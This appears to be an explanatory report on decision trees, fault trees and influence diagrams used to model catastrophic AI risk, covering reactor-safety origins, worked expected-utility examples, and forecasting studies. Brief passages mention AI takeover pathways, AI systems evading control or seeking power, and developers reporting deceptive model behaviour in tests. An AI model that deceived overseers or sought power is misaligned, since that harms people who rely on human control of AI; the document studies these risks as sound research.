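# Decision trees and related models of catastrophic AI risk

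## What decision trees are and why they are applied to AI risk

A decision tree is a diagram of a choice under uncertainty. It shows the available options, the events that might follow each one, and the outcomes those events lead to. Each event has a probability and each outcome has a value, so one can calculate which option does best on average. (In machine learning, "decision tree" also means a type of classifier, which this report does not cover.) Researchers have adapted decision trees and several related diagrams from business planning and nuclear engineering to study whether AI could cause a catastrophe and what anyone should do about it.

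Work on AI risk has no agreed threshold for how large a "catastrophe" must be. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) considers a far larger catastrophe, in which an AI system much more intelligent than people takes control from humanity and causes a global disaster, possibly human extinction. The same diagrams can be used for both, with different intermediate events and different numbers at the end.

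### A tree small enough to solve in the head

Suppose someone is posting a vase worth $100 and can insure it against breakage for $6. The carrier breaks one parcel in ten.

The tree starts at a decision node, where the decision-maker picks one of several options. Here the choice is whether to insure the vase. Each option leads to a chance node, where one of several events happens, each with a stated probability. In this case the vase arrives whole (90%) or broken (10%). Every route through the tree ends at a terminal node, which has a number for how good or bad that outcome is. Without insurance, the number is 0 for a whole vase and −100 for a broken one. With insurance, it is −6 in both cases, because the insurer refunds a broken vase. A route from the start to an outcome, such as "no insurance, vase breaks", is called a pathway, and this tree has four of them.

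The number at a terminal node is a utility, which measures how much the outcome matters to the person choosing. In the vase example, dollars can serve as utilities if the seller can easily absorb the loss. A seller who needs that $100 for rent should give the broken vase a utility below −100. Utilities are much harder to assign for a catastrophe, because someone has to judge how bad a million deaths would be compared with, for instance, a year's delay to a useful medicine.

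To compare options, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The total is the option's expected utility. In symbols, for an option a,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given that one picks a, and U(o) is its utility. Leaving the vase uninsured gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−100) = −10. Insuring it gives −6. So the seller should insure, and should go on insuring unless the breakage rate falls below 6%. Larger trees have further decisions after the chance events, and analysts solve them by rolling back, that is, by working from the ends of the tree to its start.

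For the calculation to work, the branches at each chance node must form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them will occur. Their probabilities then add up to 1.

### Five kinds of diagram

An event tree has only chance nodes. It starts with an event, such as a burst cooling pipe in a nuclear reactor, and traces the possible consequences. In this example, the emergency cooling works or fails, and then the containment building holds or leaks.

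A fault tree runs in the opposite direction. It begins with one bad outcome, such as "the emergency cooling fails", and works back to the combinations of causes that would produce it. AND joins causes that must all be present (the main pump fails and so does the backup), while OR joins causes any of which is enough (a power cut or a jammed valve). *Fault Trees vs. Event Trees in Reliability Analysis* (1984) responds to a common confusion between the two kinds of tree. It holds that event trees handle order and timing better, while fault trees are better for finding and simplifying failure scenarios.

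A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities whose arrows show which probabilities depend on which. Several arrows can meet at one quantity, so the diagram need not branch like a tree. It is useful because evidence about one quantity changes the probabilities of the others. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cyberattack in several stages, where the later stages can succeed only if the earlier ones did. Simpler models often treat such stages as independent or nearly so.

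An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with decision nodes and values added. It can represent the same problem as a decision tree in much less space. With ten yes-or-no events in sequence, a full decision tree has 1,024 end points for every option, whereas an influence diagram represents the events with ten nodes and some arrows.

Only decision trees and influence diagrams include a choice. An analyst can use an event tree, a fault tree or a Bayesian network to estimate how likely a meltdown is and to find a plant's weak points, but those diagrams don't represent the owner's options or preferences. This limitation is easy to overlook in the literature on AI because authors often present risk models as guidance for decisions. A probability of disaster can determine what to do only after someone has specified what the alternatives are, how each would change that probability, and what drawbacks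 each has.

### Origins in decision analysis and reactor safety

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, gave decision analysis its name in the 1960s. At a seminar for General Electric executives, a participant asked him whether his teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard said "Of course" and then spent the night wondering how, according to *Engineering Good Decisions* (Matheson et al., 2026). Statisticians already had a theory of choice under uncertainty, and Howard wanted a practical way to apply it to large, messy problems. His group at the Stanford Research Institute went on to study, among other things, whether to seed hurricanes to weaken them. Howard Raiffa of Harvard University published the first book on the subject, *Decision Analysis*, in 1968. Ronald Howard and James Matheson invented influence diagrams in the 1970s.

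Howard held that a probability expresses what a person knows and need not be an observed frequency. Someone who rejects this view will find most of the numbers in models of AI catastrophe meaningless, because the modeled events have never occurred.

Reactor engineers had faced the same difficulty. By the mid-1970s, about 50 commercial nuclear plants of the common water-cooled type were running in the United States, and in some 200 reactor-years of operation no core had melted. That record was weak evidence that meltdowns were rare. Even if the true rate were one per 500 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in 200 would be about two in three. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, therefore had to estimate the meltdown rate without being able to measure it from the operating record.

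It did so by breaking the accident into smaller events. Event trees laid out thousands of possible accident paths from an initial failure in the plant. Each path depended on whether certain safety systems worked. Often there was no record of those systems failing completely either, so the team drew a fault tree for each one, tracing its failure to pumps, valves, and operator and maintenance errors, for which data did exist. Combining these data with the trees gave an estimate of one core melt about every 20,000 years for each reactor, or a one in 200 chance each year across the 100 reactors the team expected by about 1980.

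The study's later reputation is a warning about which parts of such work to trust. In 1978 a review committee under the physicist Hal Lewis praised the methods but found that the team had greatly understated its uncertainties. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant, a type of accident that the study had found to be more important than people had thought. Robert Budnitz, who sat on the Lewis committee, said about forty years later that the study had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right", as Bartel reports in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (2016). On that account, the study described very well how accidents could happen, but its summary presented the totals with too much confidence.

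### Why AI risk invites such models

Rasmussen's team used trees in 1975 because there was no series of past reactor catastrophes from which to estimate a frequency. AI catastrophe presents the same problem. Developers have to decide whether to release a model or hold it back, and governments have to decide whether to regulate now or wait, before enough disasters have happened to estimate how often they occur.

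Breaking the question into parts makes it somewhat easier to study. Nobody has data on AI-assisted pandemics, but an experimenter can test whether a model helps a novice with a particular laboratory step that may be part of a pathway to one. A diagram also shows people where they disagree. Two experts who put the risk at 1% and 30% may differ over a single branch. Jackson and colleagues observe that most writing on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, which makes it hard to use for ranking safety measures or comparing policies. Barrett and Baum argue that even without numbers, a diagram can show which early events to watch for and where an intervention might stop the sequence.

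When the US Atomic Energy Commission prepared its first big report on reactor accidents, in 1957, some of the experts it consulted refused to give a probability because they thought doing so would lend credence to the idea that such a number could exist. The later reactor study partly answered this objection, but it could draw on failure records for physical parts, and engineers could list the ways a reactor might fail. Jackson and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI systems operate in open-ended settings where nobody can set such bounds in advance. The method used for reactors therefore relies on information that is scarce for AI, and how much this matters has to be judged separately for each risk model.

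### What the law now asks for

Regulators have started to require this kind of analysis without settling how to do it.

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and heavier ones on providers of the most advanced models, those that may pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties, and the European Commission has confirmed that it is an adequate means of showing compliance. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the part of the Code on systemic risk, which its drafters assumed would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Signatories commit to writing scenarios for each systemic risk, modelling the risk with "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods", and estimating the probability and severity of harm. The estimate may be a probability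 distribution or a single word such as "moderate".

The Code then requires signatories to use the estimate to decide whether to go ahead with a model. They may proceed only after judging its risks acceptable, with a safety margin. Otherwise they must first take appropriate measures, such as adding safeguards and reassessing the risk, or keeping the model off the market. This choice is a decision node, and a risk estimate alone covers only part of the tree around it.

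The duties behind the Code are now enforceable. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Providers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The EU postponed other parts of the Act in 2026, but not the obligations on general-purpose models, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

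California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a model above a set threshold of training computation, to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they deploy a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. A developer could probably meet this duty to assess risk without drawing a tree of any kind.

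European signatories promise to use the "state of the art," but Jackson and colleagues, who convened 22 experts on the subject, report no consensus on what that is.

### Two assumptions

A company that reaches for a decision tree to meet these demands takes on two assumptions, and the vase is enough to show both.

One is that the branches at every node form a partition, covering every possibility without overlapping. The seller's tree has branches for a whole vase and a broken one, but none for a parcel that never arrives. If the carrier loses three parcels in a hundred on top of the ten it breaks, posting the vase uninsured costs $13 on average, and nothing in the calculation that produced $10 reveals the omission. The reactor team conceded that it could not prove it had considered every accident sequence. It rested its confidence partly on physics, since a large release of radioactivity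 could happen only if the fuel melted. Nobody has identified an equivalent event that every AI catastrophe would have to involve. Existing lists of AI risks also contain overlapping entries. The AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has many, and adding up the probabilities of overlapping branches counts some disasters twice.

The other assumption is that nobody decides what happens at a chance node. Barrett and Baum describe the random variables in an influence diagram as "determined by factors external to the model", which suits weather and metal fatigue. But suppose that insuring the vase means putting a sticker on the box that gives its value, and that a thief works in the sorting office. The chance of losing the parcel now depends on the seller's choice, because the thief can see the sticker and wants valuable parcels. The seller could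 still assign a separate probability of theft to each option, but a record of past parcels without stickers would be a poor guide to the risk for a parcel with one.

The thief is an agent, meaning a person, organisation, state or AI system that chooses based on its aims and what it knows. Models of AI catastrophe include many agents. A rival developer may speed up because a competitor has slowed down, and an attacker, unlike a corroded valve, may look for whichever safeguard a company left weakest. In Barrett and Baum's fault tree, one condition for catastrophe is that nobody has deterred the AI system from acting unsafely. They define deterring an agent as convincing it that an action is against its own interest, so the probability of that condition depends on how the AI system would reason about the people trying to deter it.

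## How a tree turns probabilities and values into a recommended policy

The vase seller made one choice and then waited, so one sum per option was enough. When choices and events alternate, an analyst needs a procedure for working through the whole tree. Rolling back gives every node a value V, starting with the terminal nodes and finishing at the first decision:

- At a terminal node, V = U(o), the utility of the outcome o.
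- At a chance node, V = Σ pᵢVᵢ, the average of the values of the nodes that follow, weighted by their probabilities pᵢ.
- At a decision node, V = max Vᵢ, the value of the best option there.

The analyst works backwards because the value of an early choice depends on the later choices it leads to. For instance, the analyst must work out whether an option would ever be used before judging whether it is worth keeping open. When the analyst reaches the start of the tree, every decision node has its best option marked. Together, the marked options form a policy, which is an instruction for each situation the tree allows for ("wait, and if the tests go badly, cancel").

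### An invented example: train now or wait a year

Suppose a developer is ready to train its next AI model. It can train now or delay for a year to work on safety. The numbers in this example are invented.

If the developer trains now, the chance of catastrophe is 0.10. If it delays for a year to work on safety, a rival overtakes it with probability r = 0.2. (The rival would really be making its own choice, but this tree treats it as a chance event.) If the rival overtakes, the chance of catastrophe is 0.20, because the rival is less careful. If it doesn't, the safety work lowers the chance to 0.04.

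The developer assigns a utility of 0 to catastrophe, 1 to no catastrophe and no delay, and 0.98 to no catastrophe but benefits that arrive a year late. The developer would therefore accept up to a 2% risk of catastrophe to avoid the delay.

| Pathway | Probability, given the option | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Train now, catastrophe | 0.10 | 0 |
| Train now, no catastrophe | 0.90 | 1 |
| Delay, rival overtakes, catastrophe | 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.040 | 0 |
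| Delay, rival overtakes, no catastrophe | 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.160 | 0.98 |
| Delay, rival stays behind, catastrophe | 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 | 0 |
| Delay, rival stays behind, no catastrophe | 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.768 | 0.98 |

Rolling back starts at the right-hand end of the tree. If the rival overtakes, the developer can expect 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784. If the rival stays behind, it can expect 0.96 × 0.98 = 0.941. Averaging these with the rival's probabilities gives the value of delay:

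0.98 × (0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.80) = 0.909.

Training now is worth 0.90, so the developer should delay. The margin is thin, less than 0.01.

### How far the numbers can move

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs to see when the recommendation changes. To test r, one sets the two options equal and solves:

0.98 × [(1 − r) × 0.96 + r × 0.80] = 0.90, which gives r ≈ 0.26.

So delay is no longer the best policy once the rival's chance of overtaking exceeds about 26%. The same calculation gives a break-even point for each of the other inputs if the rest are held fixed.

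| Input | Value used | Delay is best while it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival overtakes | 0.20 | below 0.26 |
| Chance of catastrophe if the developer trains now | 0.10 | above 0.091 |
| Chance of catastrophe after a delay, rival behind | 0.04 | below 0.052 |
| Chance of catastrophe after a delay, rival ahead | 0.20 | below 0.248 |
| Utility of no catastrophe after a delay | 0.98 | above 0.970 |

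This table is more useful than the recommendation itself. Two advisers who put r at 0.05 and 0.25 disagree a great deal about the rival, but both should favour delay, so they don't need to settle that disagreement. In the second row, a developer would have to distinguish a 9% chance of catastrophe from a 10% chance to know which option is better, and it is hard to imagine a developer that could.

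Changing one input at a time can also make a result look more robust than it is. Delay remains the better option if only r rises to 0.24, or if only the chance of catastrophe after an undisturbed delay rises to 0.045, but training now is narrowly better if both rise. Analysts therefore often use Monte Carlo simulation, drawing all the uncertain inputs at random many thousands of times and counting how often each option comes out best.

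### When the values decide

The last row of the table concerns a value rather than a probability. A second developer could accept every probability in the tree but be willing to run a 4% risk of catastrophe to avoid a year's delay. Its utility for a delayed success is then 0.96 and the expected utility of delay is 0.891, so it should train now. No evidence about AI could settle the disagreement between the two developers, because they already agree on the probabilities and differ only in how much they mind a delay.

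Delay might sacrifice large benefits. If the model would speed up medical research, some people who could have lived would die during the extra year. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones recalls the "surprising finding" of his earlier paper, that relatively large one-time extinction risks can be worth taking if AI lowers mortality. But someone who thinks mainly of the generations that extinction would prevent will accept almost no risk to gain a year.

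Caring more about extinction doesn't always favour delay. As the utility of a delayed success rises towards 1, the break-even point for r rises from 0.26 to 0.375, but no higher. Beyond 0.375, the rival is so likely to get ahead that delay makes catastrophe more likely than training now does. Someone who cares only about avoiding extinction should then want the developer to train at once. In this example, values determine whether to delay only over a middle range of probabilities.

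The example also does not specify whose values belong at the ends of the tree. A developer's shareholders receive much of the gain from training early, while a catastrophe would harm everyone. A government could therefore copy the developer's tree, change only the utilities, and reach the opposite recommendation.

Jones's 2025 paper shows how much can follow from quite ordinary values. It assumes that people will develop AI and asks what share of national income they should spend on making it safer. In effect this is a tree whose decision node has a continuous range of options, followed by a chance node at which humanity survives or doesn't. The best share s satisfies

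s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here η is the percentage by which extinction risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, and average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so v is about 180. With cautious guesses of 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, s is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or about 1.8% of GDP.

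Jones's full model usually recommends spending more. Its baseline assumes a 1% extinction risk over the next decade, half of which spending could remove, and recommends spending 15.8% of GDP a year. If the assumed risk is 0.5%, the recommendation falls to 8.3%. In most of the cases Jones tried, the model recommended at least 1% of GDP. In some cases it recommended spending nothing, mainly where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. The weakest input is probably the effectiveness of the spending. The baseline assumes that spending a year's GDP on safety would eliminate half of the removable risk, and Jones tests values from zero to nearly all of it.

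None of these results gives any weight to future generations. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue for a similar approach. They hold that the interests of people alive today are enough to justify governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes than they do now, and that an argument from those interests "does not overshoot", as they think the argument from future generations does.

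### Very large values and very small probabilities

The method can overshoot. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017), a paper on global catastrophic risk (GCR), cites published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe that range from $10 billion to infinity.

If catastrophe has a utility of minus infinity, expected utility cannot be used to choose between training now and delaying. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if the developer trains now and 7.2% if it delays (the sum of the two delay pathways that end in catastrophe), but both options have an expected utility of minus infinity.

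Values that are finite but enormous cause a subtler problem. Suppose a funder must choose between a grant that will certainly save 1,000 lives and one that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a trillion. If extinction means the loss of the 8 billion people now alive, the second grant saves 0.008 lives on average, and the first is far better. If it also means the loss of 10¹⁶ people who might otherwise live in the future, the second grant saves 10,000 lives on average and becomes the better choice. But if the reduction is only one in a hundred trillion, that figure falls to 100, and the first grant is better again. No experiment or track record could distinguish those two probabilities, or even show that the second grant lowers the risk instead of raising it, so the recommendation depends on a guess.

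Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if a tiny chance of a vast enough benefit always outweighs a sure and substantial good. Each way of avoiding this has a drawback. One can cap utilities, so that no outcome counts for more than a fixed amount, but close to the cap a further billion deaths hardly matters. One can ignore any probability below some threshold, say one in 1,000, but then if 500 developers each ran an independent one-in-2,000 risk of disaster, each could ignore it, even though the chance of at least one disaster would be about 22%.

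Fanaticism may be a less pressing problem for AI than it first looks, because many people who have thought about the risk put it far above one in a trillion. A sceptic's estimate of 0.25% and a worried expert's 17% are both in the range where Jones's kind of calculation works with ordinary values. Fanaticism becomes a concern when someone uses the size of the future to justify a project whose effect on the risk is tiny and unmeasured.

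### What it is worth to learn something first

The developer in the example might do better by gathering information before it chooses. The value of that information is the expected utility of choosing after learning it, minus the expected utility of choosing without it.

Suppose the developer could learn for certain whether the rival would overtake it during a delay. The chance node for the rival now comes before the decision. If the rival would overtake (probability 0.2), the developer should train now and get 0.90, since delay would be worth only 0.784. If the rival would stay behind (0.8), it should delay and get 0.941. So

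0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.941 = 0.933.

Without the information, the best expected value was 0.909. The information therefore adds 0.023 (calculated before rounding), which is about as good as cutting the chance of catastrophe by 2.3 percentage points. The solution is also now a conditional policy of training at once if the rival would overtake and waiting otherwise.

Real information is seldom certain. Suppose an informant is right 80% of the time, whether or not the rival will overtake. If the informant predicts that the rival will overtake, the developer's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, well past the break-even point of 0.26, and it should train now. If the informant predicts the opposite, the probability drops to about 0.06 and it should delay. The informant's prediction is worth 0.012, roughly half as much as certainty. Information has value in this sense only if some possible answer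 would change the choice, so an informant who is right 58% of the time is worth nothing. Even a prediction that the rival will overtake would raise the probability only to just short of 0.26, and the developer would delay either way.

Analysts can also use the tree to compare the value of different kinds of information. If tests could show for certain whether training now would cause a catastrophe, the developer would train if it was safe and delay if it wasn't. This would raise its expected utility by about 0.081, assuming the test result didn't change the estimated risks after a delay. On these invented numbers, perfect safety tests would be worth about three and a half times as much as perfect intelligence about the rival.

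### Barrett's method for global catastrophes

Barrett applied this reasoning to how much funders should spend on studying catastrophic risks rather than reducing them directly. The tree begins with a decision about whether to do research. With research, the decision-maker learns whether the risk is high or low and then decides whether to pay for protection. Without it, the decision-maker has to choose before finding out. Barrett calculates the value of perfect information, which removes all uncertainty. No real research does that, so the result is an upper limit on what research could be worth.

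The usual calculation needs a price for a catastrophe, and Barrett wanted to avoid one, given the spread from $10 billion to infinity. He therefore ranks protective measures by how much they reduce the yearly probability of catastrophe per dollar. If every catastrophe counts as equally bad, its value multiplies every measure's score by the same amount and drops out of the comparison. The value of research is then

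E[ c_before × (Δp_after / Δp_before) − c_after ],

where c is the cost of the best measure and Δp is the reduction in probability it achieves. "Before" refers to the measure that looks best on present knowledge, and "after" to the one that looks best once the research is done. E stands for the average over everything the research might find.

Suppose the measure that looks best today costs $10 billion and lowers the yearly risk by two in a million. Research then reveals another measure that lowers it by three in a million at the same cost. At the first measure's cost per unit of risk reduction, a reduction of three in a million would cost $15 billion. The funder could therefore pay up to $5 billion for the research and still get at least as much safety per dollar as before.

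Barrett's illustration covers asteroids, dark comets (which telescopes can easily miss), and nuclear war, but not AI. It compares tracking and deflecting asteroids, which would cost $7.5 billion, with storing a year's food for everyone on Earth, which would cost $1.8 trillion. The food would help after any of the three disasters, while deflection would help only against visible asteroids. Food storage reduces risk more than twice as much per dollar as deflection if the model includes nuclear war, but deflection is about 20 times better if it doesn't. An agency responsible only for objects from space would therefore choose differently from one responsible for all three risks, even if both used the same data.

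Perfect information is worth $2 billion with nuclear war included and $400 million without it. The formula suggests that these two figures arise in different ways. With nuclear war included, there is a 20% chance that deflection is the better buy, but learning this would improve the use of only a few billion dollars. Without nuclear war, food storage has a one in 1,000 chance of being better, but even that small chance makes the information valuable because the programme in question costs $1.8 trillion.

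Barrett rightly calls the models "very simple" and "notional". The yearly probability of a nuclear war severe enough to count as a catastrophe, for example, is given as a range from zero to one in 1,000. Even with better data, a funder could use the method to rank protective measures but not to decide when to stop buying them, because it doesn't put a monetary value on a catastrophe. It also couldn't solve the train-or-delay example, where the difficulty is weighing safety against lost benefits.

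### Which questions would change forecasters' minds

Barrett's research programme could aim at known unknowns, such as the number of dark comets. With AI, it is less clear what to find out. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, used interviews to look for the most informative questions.

The team interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting world events, for about an hour each. The interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The interviewer then asked for an event, at least 10% likely, that would change that probability a lot if it happened by 2030, and then for others at later dates. The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters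 rated the questions, spending about a minute on each. The team used these and other ratings to choose a shorter list, and the same eight then spent about 20 minutes on each question in it.

The study calls its measure "value of information", but the term means something different here. For each question, a superforecaster gave the probability of a yes, P(c), and the probability of extinction given a yes, P(U | c). Together with the overall probability of extinction, P(U), these determine the probability given a no. The measure then uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, which for a yes-or-no matter with probability p is

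H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

Entropy is zero when one is certain and highest at p = 0.5. A question's score is the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average:

[H(P(U)) − P(c) × H(P(U | c)) − P(not c) × H(P(U | not c))] / H(P(U)).

A question that settled the matter completely would score 100%.

The study includes no decision node. A high score means that the answer would change a person's beliefs, but it might not change what anybody should do. In the train-or-delay example, news that lowered the rival's chance of overtaking from 0.20 to 0.02 would be very informative, but the developer would delay either way. Converting the study's scores into values of information, as defined earlier, would require adding the options and the utilities.

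The main result compares questions from the interviews with popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions with answers due by about 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 40). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but that difference was not statistically significant. One of the popular questions was whether a language model would beat a top grandmaster at chess by the end of 2028. This question, Manifold's *Will a large language model beat a super grandmaster playing chess*, had attracted about 2,100 traders by March 2026, and the superforecasters scored it at 0.00%.

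The interview questions due by 2030 reduced a superforecaster's uncertainty by an average of only about 1.2%, even though this was nine times as much as the platform questions did. The comparison also somewhat favored the interview questions, because McCaslin and colleagues chose them partly for their high scores and chose the platform questions for their popularity. They say the result should not be surprising, since the platforms don't try to find informative questions.

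With eight respondents, one person's answers can largely determine a question's average score. The top-scoring question for 2030 asks whether AI systems will shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, or housing and jobs. Its average score was 3.55%, but one respondent's score was 25% and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. That respondent gave the event a 0.5% chance of happening and said it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, which means that half of their total probability of extinction came from scenarios in which the event happens.

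The scores were also unstable. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the superforecasters' quick ratings and their longer ones was only 0.03. Everyone who gave quick ratings scored a question about revenue from deep learning at zero, but it ranked second in the longer survey. Extra thought and some changes of wording may explain part of this. But the statistically significant result comes from these same questions, so I would treat "nine times" as a sign that interviewing experts is worth trying again with more people, not as a measurement.

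Eleven experts also rated some of the questions, with four to six experts rating each one. Their average probability of extinction was 17%, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. The two groups also wanted answers to different questions.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people and the world's response barely lowers the risk of a repeat | 6.3% | not asked |
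| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, AI spending is very high, experts find AI hard to make safe, and politicians pay little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and, in experts' judgment, reliably on our side | 0.4% | 14.7% |

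The superforecasters mostly wanted evidence of actual harm, while the experts cared more about whether anyone had learned to make AI systems safe. A research programme that settled the superforecasters' doubts might therefore leave the experts' views unchanged. A related project by the same institute, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, found a similar split between worried and sceptical forecasters.

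The experts also expected to learn little soon. Their 2030 questions averaged 0.63%, compared with 5.9% for the later ones. If these few experts are right, most of the evidence that would change their minds about extinction won't arrive this decade, so people who argue for putting off decisions about AI until the evidence improves may have to wait longer than that.

Even the direction of an update can be unclear, because bad news can raise or lower the risk depending on how people respond to it. The experts thought extinction would be about 1.9 times as likely if AI systems shut people out of ordinary life by 2030. A reader of the study's online summary objected that such an event might frighten governments into acting, which would make extinction less likely. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that in its other project a similar group had lowered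 its estimate after imagining AI disasters that killed many people.

### What has resolved so far

Only five of the 75 questions have dates before 2030, and only one is due in 2026. That question is whether AI will have reached at least two of three milestones: writing three review articles for good academic journals without human help, writing three commercial apps without human help, and becoming indispensable to most leading mechanical engineering researchers. It was not on the shorter list, so the answer won't test the main result.

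As worded, one question on the shorter list already seems to have the answer yes. It asks whether, by 2030, a leading developer will publicly report that one of its own state-of-the-art systems behaved deceptively, and developers have published such reports. The superforecasters had given this a 32% chance, and said on average that it would make extinction about three times as likely. They might reasonably refuse to triple their estimates now, because the final wording accepts a developer's report of deception in a laboratory test. That is much weaker evidence than the expert who suggested the question had in mind, which was a system in actual use that did something bad, followed by an investigation showing that it was no mistake.

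McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the forecasters again from 2030 onwards to see whether they change their minds as they predicted. In the meantime, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast four of the most informative questions, along with the chance of extinction given each answer. Manifold has a similar set, which was still open in May 2026 but had hardly any trading.

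Such forecasts are hard to keep consistent, as the Manifold prices show. The overall chance of extinction has to lie between the chance if an event happens and the chance if it doesn't. On Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100*, the chance was 45% if developers shut down a power-seeking AI system by 2050 and 13% if they didn't. It was 13% if revenue from deep learning doubled every two years until 2030 and 5% if it didn't. Both pairs can be right only if the overall chance is 13%, which would require the shutdown to be impossible and the doubling to be certain. But the dozen people who forecast the shutdown on Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* put its probability at 70%.

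## Fault trees and influence diagrams of AI catastrophe

Someone can estimate a 5% chance of extinction from AI without having a particular route in mind. Three models published between 2012 and 2022 lay out the routes. They range from a single chance node to a map of the main disputes about AI risk. None has a complete set of probabilities that its makers were prepared to defend.

### Muehlhauser's tree: which event comes first

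Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, an AI risk nonprofit, drew the simplest of the three in April 2012 for *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series of online posts. The diagram begins with one chance node showing which of five events happens first.

| Event that comes first | Probability |
|---|---|
| Friendly AI (superhuman AI with aims that are good for people) | 0.01 |
| Unfriendly AI (superhuman AI without such aims) | 0.52 |
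| Whole brain emulation (a working copy of a human brain in software) | 0.07 |
| Doom from some other cause | 0.35 |
| Other | 0.05 |

Muehlhauser chose these probabilities only to illustrate the method. Only doom was assigned a utility, which was 0, so the tree could not be rolled back to calculate expected utilities.

The word "first" makes the branches mutually exclusive. People could build brain emulations in one decade and unfriendly AI in the next, but only one of these can happen first. The "Other" branch makes the list exhaustive. However, the first event may not determine the outcome. A world that reaches brain emulation first could still build unfriendly AI later, so Muehlhauser suggested adding branches downstream.

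Ordering the events also means that lowering the probability of one branch raises the probabilities of others, which can mislead. If governments prevented every disaster in the "doom" branch, and its 0.35 were spread proportionally over the other four branches, the probability that unfriendly AI comes first would rise from 0.52 to 0.80. Someone looking only at the unfriendly AI branch would conclude that the governments had made things worse, even though the probability that either a "doom" disaster or unfriendly AI comes first would have fallen from 0.87 to 0.80.

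Muehlhauser also added an intervention called a "private push", in which a private funder who cares about safety invests at least $30 billion in brain emulation within 30 years. The hope was that this funder would develop brain emulation before any state did, emulate some AI safety researchers, and have them work out how to build friendly AI before anyone built unfriendly AI.

A reader spotted a mistake in this version. Branches with labels such as "friendly AI, given a private push" and "friendly AI, given no private push" all led from the same node, but the probabilities given a push have to add up to 1 by themselves, and so do those given no push. The reader proposed either giving the push its own node, with the outcomes branching from it, or using joint probabilities (such as the chance of both a push and friendly AI).

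The difference between joint and conditional probabilities matters a great deal to a funder. Suppose a push has a 10% chance of happening, and friendly AI comes first 6% of the time with a push and 1% without one. The joint probabilities are then 0.006 for a push with friendly AI and 0.009 for friendly AI without a push. A funder who mistook these for conditional probabilities would think that a push made friendly AI less likely, when a push actually makes friendly AI six times as likely. For the funder, the push is also a choice, so it belongs at a decision node and needs no probability.

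Another reader objected to the categories themselves. "Unfriendly AI" covers both a careless company's product and a failed attempt at friendly AI, and there is no reason to expect the two to be equally likely or to have the same remedy.

### Why large trees give way to influence diagrams

Muehlhauser imagined a tree with hundreds or thousands of nodes, and software that would vary the inputs to find which actions helped most. But he doubted that a tree could get that large, and said that a project with more resources would probably use influence diagrams instead.

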